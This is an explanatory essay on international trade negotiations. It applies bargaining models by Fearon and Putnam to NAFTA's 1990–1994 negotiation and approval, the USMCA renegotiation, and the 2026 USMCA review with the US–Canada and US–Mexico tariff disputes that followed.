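The deadline must also be believable. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out in 1967. The administration had not asked Congress for an extension, which helped convince other governments that the Americans could not keep negotiating. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community were still waiting for each other to give way on farm subsidies when the president's authority expired in December 1990.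 Congress extended the authority to June 1993, and that date also passed without a deal.

### Evidence for and against the model

The claim is hard to test directly because nobody can observe how much a government values the future, so Fearon compares types of agreement instead. States often agree quickly on short-term cooperation, such as joint action to steady a currency, while disputes over territory can last for decades. Russia and Japan, for example, have long forgone better relations and more trade because neither will yield over the Kuril Islands. The pattern fits the model, but land also arouses national feeling and is hard to divide, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expected duration.

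Fearon's main historical case is the arms race of the 1950s. President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a 1955 memo that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American military output, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. This closely matches the strategy in Fearon's model. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes instead that most US officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could have reached. If he is right, they were not holding out for better terms, because no terms were acceptable. Dulles's memo supports Fearon, but one official's reasoning does not show what settlement the government would have accepted.

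*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) is a later and more systematic test, based on a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements without a set end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. This is the best direct evidence for the first half of the trade-off. But negotiators chose how long each agreement would last, and they may have chosen short terms for subjects that were easier to settle anyway.

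*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a related idea in a laboratory, where the researcher could control how likely the players were to meet again. One player proposed how to divide a resource. If the other refused, both paid a cost and a lottery gave the whole resource to one of them. The players knew that their chances in the lottery would shift. They failed to agree more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially once they had experience with it.

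Bargaining got worse in Tingley's experiment for a different reason than in Fearon's 1998 model. A player who was about to become weaker had reason to fight early, because the other player could not credibly promise to be generous later. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser, or a successor, may later gain by breaking it. The experiment shows that a longer future can make bargaining worse, but not that states hold out for the reason Fearon gives.

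Studies of completed negotiations tend to find that governments worried more about who would make concessions than about cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of broken promises hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But these studies may understate the problem of enforcement, because governments negotiate seriously mainly when they expect to be able to enforce the result, and the studies leave out talks that never started. In nuclear arms control, for example, reconnaissance satellites made it possible in the early 1960s to monitor missiles without inspectors on the ground. When the superpowers later negotiated limits, the main obstacle was agreeing on which weapons to count and how many each side could keep.

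### Deals that the parties can revise

Losing the first negotiation matters less if the parties can change the terms later. Koremenos and colleagues present flexible terms as an answer to Fearon's trade-off. They cite a model by Lutz-Alexander Busch and Barbara Koremenos in which a series of shorter agreements can, under certain conditions, avoid the losses from bargaining over one long agreement. In the model, each side still complies because it wants the next agreement.

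The worked example shows both the appeal and the risk. Suppose that the deal with an expected life of 20 years comes up for revision once every four years on average. The winner can now count on the better terms only until the next revision, so the prize falls from 20 to 2/(0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25), or 5.7. What happens next depends on how the parties handle revisions:

| Long-lived deal | Delay before the first agreement | Expected value to each side |
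|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | 3.3 years | 40 |
| Each revision starts a new standoff that suspends the deal | 1.0 year | 40 |
| The first revision brings an even split without a standoff | 0.9 years | 47 |

Allowing revision speeds up the first agreement in both cases, and the weaker side still has enough at stake to comply. But if the parties fight over every revision as hard as they fought over the original terms, they gain nothing overall. They can expect five revisions during the life of the deal, which together with the original negotiation would add up to 5.7 years of deadlock, compared with 3.3 under fixed terms. Flexibility helps only if the parties lose less while revising than while negotiating from scratch, for instance because the old terms stay in force during the talks.

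Flexibility also helps when governments do not know who will benefit most from an agreement. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models states that learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains and then renegotiate it. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that states use end dates more when the future is more uncertain and when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports end dates in over 80% of a random sample of economic agreements.

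An end date is a blunt form of flexibility, because a party can let the whole agreement lapse by doing nothing. A policy brief on climate treaties from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends commitments that last indefinitely unless all the parties accept a change. It notes that trade agreements seldom expire but that governments often renegotiate them. Indefinite commitments protect long-term investment, but requiring everyone to accept changes lets any one party hold out against a revision. However, the brief says a small group of countries that hopes others will join later is better off with a shorter agreement.

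Revision also becomes harder as membership grows, so Koremenos and colleagues expect larger groups to write less flexible agreements. They note that commodity agreements among about 40 countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies.

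## Winning approval at home: NAFTA, 1990 to 1994

A government that has agreed terms with its partners still has to win approval at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains both with foreign governments and with legislators, interest groups and voters at home, who can reject the deal. Robert Strauss, who led the US side in the global trade talks of the late 1970s, recalled spending as much time negotiating with Congress, industry and labor as with other countries.

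A country's win-set is all the deals it would approve in a yes-or-no vote. Governments can conclude only a deal that lies in every country's win-set. Approval doesn't have to involve a formal vote. For example, unions have a say in an austerity program if they can wreck it by refusing to cooperate, and a dictator may need the army's consent.

### The advantage and danger of a narrow win-set

A wide win-set makes a deal easier to reach, but it lets the other side push for more. A negotiator with a narrow win-set can truthfully say that the legislature would never accept worse terms. During talks on the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that a treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

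This example adapts a diagram by Putnam, with illustrative numbers. Countries A and B are dividing gains worth 100, and their negotiators settle on the midpoint of the range that both countries would approve. B's legislature insists on at least 30.

- If A's legislature also insists on at least 30, A could get anything from 30 to 70, and it settles for 50.
- If A requires a two-thirds vote and this raises its minimum to 50, the range shrinks to between 50 and 70, and A gets 60.
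- If A requires unanimity and its minimum rises to 75, no division satisfies both legislatures, and neither country gets anything.

In practice, A does not know B's minimum. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60:

| A's minimum | Chance that a deal is possible | A's average share if there is a deal | A's average result overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
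| 50 | 75% | 57.5 | 43 |
| 60 | 50% | 65 | 32.5 |
| 70 | 25% | 72.5 | 18 |

A stricter legislature helps A until its demands start to put the deal at risk. Beyond that point, in this example, A loses more than it gains. Legislatures can easily go that far, because legislators choose demands to suit their voters, not to get the negotiator the best result. Governments also misjudge each other's politics. Putnam found that negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about what was happening inside the other governments.

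A narrow win-set also makes a government more likely to sign a deal in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A partner that fears such a refusal will ask for more in return for signing.

Leaders can widen a win-set by offering concessions to people who might change their vote. Putnam argues that leaders should judge such a concession by how much it improves the odds of approval, not by its value to the country as a whole. A small favor for an undecided legislator can therefore improve those odds more than a large one for a committed supporter.

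### From proposal to signature

Mexico asked for the talks that led to NAFTA. Julius Katz, then a senior US trade official, recalls in an oral history (ADST, 2017) that this was a sharp change for a country with a long history of antipathy toward the United States. President Carlos Salinas had been opening Mexico's economy and wanted foreign investment and secure access to the American market. He and President George H. W. Bush endorsed the idea of a trade agreement in June 1990.

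The United States wanted to sell more to Mexico and to make Salinas's reforms harder to reverse. In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Bush said that US exports to Mexico had nearly tripled in five years and that the agreement would help "lock in these gains". Canada had a 1988 free trade agreement with the United States and joined the talks in February 1991, largely to protect its benefits under that agreement.

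Congress could have stopped NAFTA before formal talks began. Fast track, which guarantees a trade deal a vote without amendments, covered only agreements signed before June 1, 1991. Bush could extend it for two years unless either house objected. He asked for the extension on March 1, and five days later opponents introduced resolutions to block it. The extension also covered the much larger Uruguay Round, but Congress held almost ten times as many hearings on trade with Mexico as on the Uruguay Round, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fast-Track Legislative Procedures for Trade Agreements* (1999).

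Environmental, consumer and human rights groups joined the labor unions in opposing the talks, forming a coalition new to trade politics. They feared that companies would move factories to Mexico for its low wages and weak environmental rules. On May 1 Bush promised a plan for the environment along the border, cooperation with Mexico on workplace safety and possible help for American workers who lost their jobs. The House let the fast-track extension stand on May 23 and the Senate did so the next day, but the House also passed a resolution tying fast track to Bush's promises. Some members argued that Congress lost nothing by allowing the talks, since it could still reject the result. Others replied that a finished agreement would be harder to vote down.

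Formal talks opened in June 1991 and produced an agreement in August 1992, 26 months after the announcement in June 1990. That is close to the average of 28 months that Moser and Rose found. The agreement took almost 17 more months to enter into force.

Farming was one of the hardest subjects to negotiate. American corn growers wanted open markets, while producers of sugar, peanuts and winter vegetables wanted protection from imports. Orden (1996) traces how these groups shaped the terms in *Agricultural Interest Group Bargaining over the North American Free Trade Agreement*. In February 1992 Mexico and the United States agreed that free trade would eventually cover all farm products. They replaced import quotas with tariffs on anything above a set quantity, and planned to phase those tariffs out over 10 to 15 years, with the full 15 for the most sensitive crops, including corn and peanuts.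 Canada refused to go that far and offered Mexico only limited terms like those in its 1988 agreement with the United States. Energy and cars were also difficult. Mexico kept its state oil monopoly, and the three governments had to settle how much of a car must come from North America for it to cross their borders duty-free.

### Clinton's side agreements and the House vote

Bush lost the presidential election in November 1992 and signed NAFTA on December 17, about a month before leaving office. His successor, Bill Clinton, had avoided taking a position until the last month of the campaign, when he backed it on the condition that supplementary agreements protect the environment, workers' rights and threatened industries.

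The new administration negotiated these side agreements from March to August 1993. The labor and environmental agreements mainly committed each country to enforce its own laws, and a third dealt with import surges. Clinton left the main text unchanged. Changing it would have required Mexico and Canada to agree again, and fast track covered only agreements reached by May 31, 1993, so a new text might not have qualified for a guaranteed vote in Congress.

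Clinton said little in NAFTA's favor while the side talks continued, which gave opponents months to make their case. His aides argued that an early endorsement would have weakened the American position in the talks. Putnam describes the same dilemma, in which preparing people at home for a compromise makes a negotiator look less firm abroad.

By early November Clinton still lacked the votes in the House. Labor unions were committed to defeating NAFTA, but most farm groups objected only to particular terms and would drop their opposition in return for the right concessions. The administration also bargained with individual members. Morris (1993), in *The Nafta nuance*, reported that one congressman gave his vote in exchange for a new development bank.

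| Who objected or was undecided | Concession | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US sugar producers | Mexico accepted a cap of 250,000 metric tons on its sugar sales to the United States for much of the transition | The industry dropped its opposition |
| Florida citrus growers | Higher tariffs would return if imports passed a set quantity and orange juice prices fell | The main growers' group dropped its opposition |
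| Florida vegetable growers | The government would buy twice as many fresh tomatoes for school lunches and delay a ban on a fumigant | The state's farm coalition against NAFTA collapsed |
| Representative Esteban Torres | A North American Development Bank | Voted yes |
| Representative Clay Shaw | Mexico pledged to extradite a man accused of raping a girl in California | Voted yes |

Sugar producers had set aside $500,000 to fight NAFTA. The main coalition of farm groups in favor had more than 140 member organizations but spent less than $100,000. The producers had more reason to fight because they expected to lose a great deal, while each of the many groups that would benefit stood to gain only a little.

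Almost a year after signing NAFTA, Mexico accepted worse terms on sugar to help Clinton win votes in Congress. Clinton could show that he lacked the votes, but Salinas could not plausibly blame a hostile legislature, because a single party had governed Mexico for decades. Putnam expects leaders of entrenched regimes to have this disadvantage in international negotiations.

The House approved NAFTA on November 17, 1993, by 234 votes to 200. The Los Angeles Times' *House Passes NAFTA, 234-200* (1993) reports that Republicans voted 132 to 43 in favor, while Democrats, the president's own party, voted 156 to 102 against. If 17 supporters had switched sides, the bill would have failed. According to Orden, the sugar deal alone was expected to influence at least a dozen votes. Almost all of Florida's 23 representatives had been on record against the agreement, but 13 of them voted for it. The concessions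 may therefore have decided the result. But members who planned to vote yes anyway had reason to appear undecided, so nobody can say how many votes the concessions changed.

The Senate approved NAFTA three days later by 61 to 38, five votes short of the two thirds that an Article II treaty would have needed. A treaty might still have passed, because Clinton had little reason to bargain for more votes than the ordinary majority he needed. But the two-thirds requirement would have given opponents much more power to extract concessions.

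### Why Canada's new government stayed

Canada's Liberals won the election of October 25, 1993, taking 177 of the 295 seats in the House of Commons. The Conservatives, whose government had negotiated NAFTA, fell from 155 seats to two. The Liberals had promised to renegotiate the agreement to get a guarantee of Canada's energy security and rules on subsidies and dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices). Parliament had already passed the law to carry out NAFTA, but the government still had to proclaim it, and Jean Chrétien, the new prime minister, threatened not to.

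On December 2 Chrétien announced that Canada would go ahead with NAFTA. His government justified the decision by citing understandings with its partners on subsidies, dumping and water, and its own declaration on energy. It also cited the side agreements on labor and the environment, which the three countries had concluded before the Liberals took office. The new understandings left NAFTA's text unchanged and mainly provided for further talks. IWA-Canada, a forest workers' union, called this a surrender in *Chretien government completely capitulates as it breaks promise to renegotiate NAFTA*. The energy declaration supports that criticism, because Canada made it alone and gained no new rights against the United States.

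Clinton and Chrétien had both asked for changes to NAFTA but had not promised to reject it outright, so modest additions let them accept it without openly reversing themselves. Both also had something to lose by refusing. A defeat in the House would have weakened Clinton with both Congress and foreign governments. By the time Chrétien decided, two weeks after the House vote, the United States and Mexico could probably have gone ahead without Canada.

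Both leaders could have stopped the agreement fairly easily because it was not yet in force. Clinton could have declined to send it to Congress, and Chrétien, who had a parliamentary majority, needed only to withhold the proclamation. Their decisions to proceed suggest that a new government may keep a deal it has criticized even when it has the power and a political reason to drop it. This probably applies less to agreements whose opponents have promised to leave.

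### Veto players and the odds of a trade agreement

Political scientists use the term veto players for the people or institutions whose consent a government needs to change policy. Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, tested whether veto players make trade agreements less likely, using data on pairs of countries among 194 states from 1950 to 1999. They scored each country from 0 to 1, with higher scores when more branches of government can check the executive and when other parties control those branches.

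Raising one country's score from the average to the highest in the data cut the pair's estimated chance of forming an agreement in a given year by more than 50%. Raising both countries' scores cut it by more than 75%. These are large relative reductions in an already small chance, since only about 0.7% of pairs formed an agreement in an average year.

In *Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements*, Mansfield and Milner (2010) extended the data to 2005 and studied ratification. Countries with few veto players were about 35% more likely to ratify an agreement than countries with many. Democracies were about 55% more likely to ratify than autocracies, even though democracies tend to have more veto players. Mansfield and Milner suggest that elected leaders use trade agreements to show voters that they are not simply giving in to industries that want protection.

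These results are compatible with Wüthrich's finding that veto players did not slow ratification, because that study covered only agreements that governments had already signed. If veto players stop the hardest deals from being signed, the rest may be ratified without unusual delay.

Leaders can win over veto players by changing a deal or offering them something in return for their support, as Clinton did. Mansfield and Milner argue that this gets harder as veto players multiply, because the foreign partner often wants the concessions that those players oppose. The scores only partly reflect NAFTA's difficulties. Democratic control of the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1993 lowers the American score, but the greatest resistance came from within the president's party.

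### The opposition that remained

The dispute continued after the vote. Thomas Donahue of the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, blamed the defeat on "an orgy of deal-making" and said unions would find it hard to support members of Congress who had voted for NAFTA. Representative Marcy Kaptur said the result had nothing to do with NAFTA's merits. The concessions that won the vote thus gave opponents another reason to regard the agreement as illegitimate.

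Opponents' main objection was about jobs. Ross Perot, an independent candidate for president in 1992, predicted a "giant sucking sound" as work moved to Mexico. David Bonior, a senior House Democrat, said 500,000 Americans would lose their jobs. Bush had said that more than 600,000 Americans already had jobs producing exports to Mexico. That figure is a poor measure of NAFTA's overall effect because it leaves out jobs lost to imports.

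Major economic studies available in 1991 forecast a small gain for the US economy and harm to few industries. They could not model some important effects well, such as how much investment would move to Mexico. Forecasts for particular industries also varied widely. Orden cites one estimate that US farm exports to Mexico would rise by $485 million a year. The Department of Agriculture predicted a rise of more than $2.5 billion after 15 years, partly because it expected NAFTA to speed up Mexico's growth.

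Later research has generally found that NAFTA had a small effect on total US output and employment, and that the effect on output was probably slightly positive. It has also found that wages grew much more slowly for less educated workers in the industries and towns most exposed to Mexican competition, including some in local services. Economists find it hard to measure these effects precisely because Mexico had a currency crisis in 1994 and 1995 and competition from China grew soon afterwards. This evidence suggests that NAFTA's opponents were wrong to expect mass unemployment but right to expect serious harm to some communities.

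The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Renegotiation and Modernization* (2018) records that critics also said NAFTA had done too little to raise labor and environmental standards abroad. The side agreements had not satisfied them. Opposition on the left lasted for decades. Donald Trump later won support on the right by attacking the trade deficit with Mexico and Canada, then reopened the agreement in 2017.

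## Reopening a deal: from NAFTA to the USMCA review of 2026

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, after campaigning against NAFTA, Canada and Mexico were open to updating the agreement but would have been content to keep most of it. Renegotiating a deal differs from negotiating a first one because the old terms stay in force if the talks fail, so a government that likes those terms can refuse to change them.

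A government that wants changes can weaken this fallback by threatening to leave. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an agreement is worth 50 a year to each of two countries. Without it, country A would still get 40 from their trade, but country B, which depends more on the other's market, would get only 10. A demands a bigger share, and both believe there is a chance *p* that A will leave if B refuses. B can then expect 50 − 40*p* if it refuses, so it should accept any share above that. A can expect 50 − 10*p* if B refuses, because A would also lose by leaving. If they settle on the midpoint of the range both would accept, A gets 50 + 15*p*.

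| Chance that A leaves if B refuses | Least that B would accept | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 40 | 53.75 | 46.25 |
| 50% | 30 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

A gains only because a breakup would hurt B more than A. If a breakup would leave both countries with 25, they would still split the total evenly, however likely A was to leave. The example also leaves out how firms respond to the risk of a breakup. If they invest less, the total shrinks while the talks go on.

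The United States was in A's position in 2017. Canada sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States and Mexico about four fifths, while the United States sent about a third of its goods exports to those two countries. But NAFTA had been in force for 23 years, and carmakers had built factories assuming that parts could cross the borders duty-free, sometimes several times before a car was finished. Ending NAFTA would have been expensive for all three countries, which made the American threat to withdraw more alarming but also harder to believe.

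The agreement's age also changed the lobbying. In 1993 the farm groups that expected to gain from NAFTA spent little promoting it. By 2017 these groups campaigned hard to keep it because their members had export markets to lose.

### What stalled the talks in 2017 and 2018

The Trump administration notified Congress in May 2017 that it intended to renegotiate NAFTA, and talks began 90 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA)* (2024). The three governments hoped to finish within months. In October the United States presented its most contentious demands, and the talks slowed.

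| Subject | NAFTA | US demand | USMCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a car that must come from North America to cross borders duty-free | 62.5% | 85%, with 50% from the United States | 75%, with 40–45% from plants paying at least $16 an hour on average |
| Duration | No end date | Five years unless renewed | 16 years, with a review in year six |
| Panels that review anti-dumping duties | Yes | Abolish them | Kept |
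| Canadian dairy market | Mostly closed | Open within ten years | About 3.6% opened |

Car rules took the longest to settle with Mexico. The American negotiators wanted to move work out of Mexican factories, where wages were much lower. But a rule that was too strict could have failed, because a carmaker could ignore it, buy parts from Asia and pay the ordinary US tariff on cars, which was only 2.5%. The wage requirement let the United States drop its demand for 50% American content while still favoring plants in the United States and Canada.

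The five-year sunset clause met the broadest opposition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), a US trade official argued in 2017 that such a clause would keep agreements from becoming outdated, since governments need political pressure to return to negotiations. Canadian and Mexican officials replied that it would create uncertainty for investors, and much of American business agreed. In May 2018 Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, offered to travel to Washington to finish the deal. He later said he did not go because Vice President Mike Pence had made accepting the sunset clause a condition of the meeting.

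A dispute over metals made the talks harder. In March 2018 the United States announced tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum, citing national security. It exempted Canada and Mexico at first, and Trump linked the exemption to a new NAFTA. When there was still no deal in June, he let the exemption lapse, and both countries retaliated.

Mexico's election first delayed the talks and then sped them up. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing opponent of the government, won the presidency on July 1, 2018, and was due to take office on December 1. The outgoing president, Enrique Peña Nieto, wanted to sign the agreement before then. López Obrador also preferred to have it settled before his term began, and he sent his own representative to the talks. His team obtained a short chapter affirming Mexico's ownership of its oil and gas. Since the incoming government had taken part, it had little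 reason to reopen the result.

US law turned the handover in Mexico into a firm deadline. Under fast track, the president had to notify Congress 90 days before signing an agreement and publish the text 60 days before. To sign on November 30, the last full day of Peña Nieto's term, the administration had to give notice by the end of August and publish the text by the end of September. The United States and Mexico announced a preliminary deal, including the 16-year term, on August 27, and Trump threatened to go ahead without Canada. Canada held out for another month before joining late on September 30. It kept the dispute panels and made some concessions on dairy.

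The talks took 13 months, less than half the average for trade agreements. The leaders signed the new agreement in Buenos Aires on November 30, 2018, with the metal tariffs still in place.

### From signature to entry into force

Democrats won control of the House of Representatives in November 2018, so Trump needed their support. On the way home from Buenos Aires, he said he would soon terminate NAFTA, but he never gave notice. Termination would have forced Congress to choose between the new agreement and none.

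Republicans also made demands. Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, warned in April 2019 that the agreement would fail unless the metal tariffs ended. The administration lifted them for Canada and Mexico the next month, and Mexico ratified in June.

House Democrats spent most of 2019 bargaining over labor, the environment and drug prices. In December the three governments signed a protocol amending the agreement. It created a procedure for acting against individual factories that deny workers their union rights, stopped countries from blocking dispute panels and removed ten years of guaranteed market protection for some advanced drugs. Mexico had to ratify a second time. As it had on sugar in 1993, Mexico accepted less favorable terms after signing so that a US president could win votes in Congress.

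The House approved the USMCA by 385 votes to 41 on December 19, 2019, the day after it impeached Trump. The Senate approved it in January by 89 to 10. The bargaining with Democrats delayed the agreement but gave it far wider support than NAFTA, which had passed the House by a margin of only 34 votes. The USMCA entered into force on July 1, 2020, more than three years after the first notice to Congress.

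### Why Trump did not leave NAFTA

Trump came close to leaving NAFTA in April 2017, when White House aides drafted an order to begin withdrawal. Trudeau and Peña Nieto telephoned him and asked him to negotiate instead. Sonny Perdue, the agriculture secretary, brought a map of the areas that would suffer most, many of which had voted for Trump.

American exporters had a lot to lose if NAFTA ended. Mexico's ordinary tariffs were on average about twice as high as American ones, so American goods would have faced higher barriers in Mexico than Mexican goods would have faced in the United States. Mexico was also one of the largest buyers of American corn, as Republican senators from farm states repeatedly told the president.

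Leaving would also have been legally complicated. NAFTA allowed a party to withdraw after six months' notice, and the Justice Department concluded that the president could do this alone. But Congress had written NAFTA's tariff cuts into American law, and lawyers disagreed about whether withdrawal would end them automatically, so businesses would probably have sued.

A threat to leave also stops being useful once the government carries it out. This one had already brought Canada and Mexico into negotiations, and by leaving, the United States would have lost both the old agreement and the chance of a better one. Trump could have given notice to add pressure and then stayed when the six months ended. He didn't try even this, which suggests that he expected the notice itself to do damage, for instance to share prices and farm incomes. All these reasons favored staying, so it's hard to say which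 mattered most.

Canada and Mexico both accepted changes they had not wanted, but the United States gave up or softened each of its most extreme demands. This is what one would expect if Canada and Mexico only partly believed the threat.

### How Article 34.7 works

The compromise on the sunset clause became Article 34.7 of the USMCA. No earlier US free trade agreement had such a provision. The Congressional Research Service and Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) describe these steps:

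1. The agreement has a term of 16 years from its entry into force, so it ends on July 1, 2036, unless the parties extend it.
2. On the sixth anniversary, July 1, 2026, the US trade representative and the Canadian and Mexican trade ministers hold a joint review. A country that wants changes must send its recommendations at least a month earlier.
3. Each head of government states in writing whether the country wants another 16-year term. If all three do, the agreement runs until 2042, and the next review takes place by July 2032.
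4. If any of them does not, the ministers must hold a review every year. The three countries can still agree to extend in any of those years.
5. If they never agree, the USMCA expires in 2036.

Governments can also amend the USMCA by mutual consent at any time, and any party can leave after six months' notice, as it could under NAFTA. Under Article 34.7, the USMCA will end in 2036 unless all three governments extend it, whereas NAFTA would have continued indefinitely. One government can block an extension, but it cannot use the review to end the agreement early.

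Some members of Congress had opposed a sunset clause, partly because they feared presidents would use it to bypass the legislature. The law that put the USMCA into effect requires the trade representative to hold a public hearing and, at least 180 days before a six-year review, to report to Congress on the American position. Jamieson Greer, the current trade representative, briefed two committees behind closed doors in December 2025 and said this met the requirements. Brookings calls the review a procedural success, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress asked for a written report.

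### The United States declines to extend

The ministers met remotely on July 1, 2026. Canada and Mexico supported a new 16-year term, but Greer said the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", citing the agreement's shortcomings and American trade deficits with both countries. The USMCA remains in force, and the ministers must now review it every year.

Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, described the main disputes after the meeting, according to Xinhua's *Mexico, U.S. remain at odds over trilateral trade agreement* (2026). Mexico opposed American tariffs on its steel, aluminum and cars, as well as seasonal arrangements for farm imports. The governments also had to negotiate new rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from North America, and ways to check that firms follow them. The talks also covered a new economic security chapter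 on access to strategic minerals and the protection of supply chains.

A thorough revision would probably require changes to American law, which are harder to get through Congress now that fast track has expired. Before the review, Brookings' *The US has formally started joint review of USMCA* predicted that the administration would seek some changes but avoid a renegotiation large enough to need congressional approval. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. The administration has since pursued separate, narrower deals with Canada and Mexico.

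### Separate talks with Mexico and Canada

Talks with Mexico have gone more smoothly. Ebrard met Greer and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on December 1 to finish an interim deal, according to a Politico report relayed in unomasuno's *Trump y Sheinbaum podrían firmar un acuerdo comercial el 14 de diciembre* (2026). Both governments hope to present it at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. President Claudia Sheinbaum said on December 4 that the deal concerns tariffs on cars, steel and aluminum and does not replace the USMCA, according to Mejía's *Acuerdo que se firmará con EU en el G-20 es sobre aranceles* (2026).

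The dispute with Canada escalated quickly. In July Trump announced 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, around 5% of Canada's exports to the United States. He relied on Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which no president had used before. It allows extra duties on countries that discriminate against American commerce, and Trump said Canada treated American cars, alcohol and cheese unfairly.

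The two governments seemed close to a settlement in August. Gillies, Wiseman and Kim (2026), in *Trump says US and Canada have a trade deal*, report that Trump postponed the tariffs for a few days and called the emerging terms very fair, and that a senior Canadian official called them very good for Canada. But Trump said Canada would eliminate its tariffs on American farm products, while Canada's minister for US trade, Dominic LeBlanc, said Canadian agriculture would remain well protected.

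Canada left the talks that month. Prime Minister Mark Carney later said that the United States had wanted to keep high tariffs on some vehicles, restrict Canada's trade deals with third countries and weaken the rules that protect Canadian culture and language. Greer disputes parts of this account, including the idea that French-language rules were a major obstacle.

The United States then imposed the tariffs, and in September Canada put tariffs on $20 billion of American goods. On September 29 the United States banned imports of Canadian alcohol, motorcycles and some dairy products. Trump has also threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars and parts to 50% on January 1, 2027. He made the threat on social media and had not issued an order by December 2, according to Reuters' *Canada taking Trump’s threat of new tariffs seriously, negotiator says* (2026).

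Carney and Trump met for just under 20 minutes on November 18, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reports that Canada again asked for an extension of the USMCA and a bilateral deal. Carney described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back". A week later, Greer said that any deal would have to accommodate Canada as well. Cars, steel, aluminum and lumber were still the main obstacles, according to *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal* (Percival, 2026).

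The American tariffs have made it harder for Canada to refuse a bad offer. In 2017 it could refuse and keep trading almost entirely duty-free, but in 2026 the tariffs stay if it refuses. The Section 338 duties have no general exemption for goods that meet the USMCA's rules, so an exporter can comply with the agreement and still pay a 50% duty. Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator with the United States, now aims for the lowest tariffs on the fewest products and doubts that a full return to free trade is possible. Canada is bargaining to recover part of what the USMCA already promised it, and the United States brought this about without giving notice that it would leave the agreement.

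### Should Canada wait?

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Canadian officials have debated whether to wait for the next president. Kapelos, Ha and Walsh (2026), in *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later*, report that Canada's top trade negotiators argued for making a deal soon in a private meeting on November 19, because they thought two more years of tariffs would do too much economic damage.

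Steve Verheul, who negotiated the USMCA for Canada, warns against an interim deal. He argues that if Canada accepts permanent minimum tariffs on steel, aluminum and cars now, free trade will be much harder to restore in the wider USMCA talks (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). Baker Pineda (2026), in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*, raises the same concern about Mexico, whose concessions could become the starting point for later North American terms.

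Fearon's model helps explain the disagreement. Governments have more reason to hold out when they expect the terms to last, so calling a deal interim should make it easier to sign, but only if both sides expect the terms to be temporary. Verheul expects them to outlast the deal. If he is right, Canada should bargain as hard as it would over a permanent agreement.

It's hard to tell who is right, because waiting is also risky. The next president might keep the tariffs, since they raise revenue and protect industries that would lobby for them. The new Congress can't help much before then. Democrats could pass a bill to end the tariffs, but they would need many Republican votes to reach the two thirds of each house that can override a veto.

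### Leverage or uncertainty?

Supporters of the USMCA's review clause, Article 34.7, expected it to keep the agreement up to date and politically accepted. Congress had paid little attention to NAFTA for years at a time, while candidates kept attacking it in elections, and by 2016 both parties' presidential nominees wanted to renegotiate it. Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative who negotiated the USMCA, argued that regular reviews would give Congress more oversight than an "eternal" agreement. Brookings describes the aim as renewing the agreement's legitimacy without repeated brinkmanship.

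The first review achieved little of this. Brookings says the governments could have updated the agreement on subjects such as digital trade, artificial intelligence, critical minerals and the labor procedure. Instead, tariffs, migration, fentanyl and organized crime dominated the public discussion. Brookings concludes that the clause needs no redesign and that governments should keep future reviews focused on the agreement itself. That may be too hopeful, because a government that can withhold something its partners want has good reason to raise whatever it cares about most, and nothing in Article 34.7 prevents it from doing so.

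The clause gives the United States some leverage. Canada and Mexico both want an extension, and refusing one does little harm to the United States, since the agreement stays in force for ten more years. This makes a threat to refuse much more believable than a threat to leave. But a refusal also puts limited pressure on Canada and Mexico, because the final deadline is in 2036 and each yearly review until then can end without a decision. In the current talks, the two countries are mainly seeking relief from tariffs that the United States imposed under other laws, and those tariffs probably give it more leverage than the clause does.

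The cost to investors is clear in principle but hard to measure. A carmaker that decided in 2026 to build a plant opening in 2029 could plan on only seven years of production before the USMCA's scheduled end, compared with 13 if the agreement had been extended. Neither period is guaranteed, because any party can leave on six months' notice, as under NAFTA.

A threat to leave an agreement can also create uncertainty, even without a sunset clause. NAFTA had no end date, yet according to Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2026* (2026), firms held back investment in 2018 while they waited to learn whether it would survive. Firms face similar doubts in 2026, but tariffs and the lack of an extension arrived together, so investment figures alone could not separate their effects.

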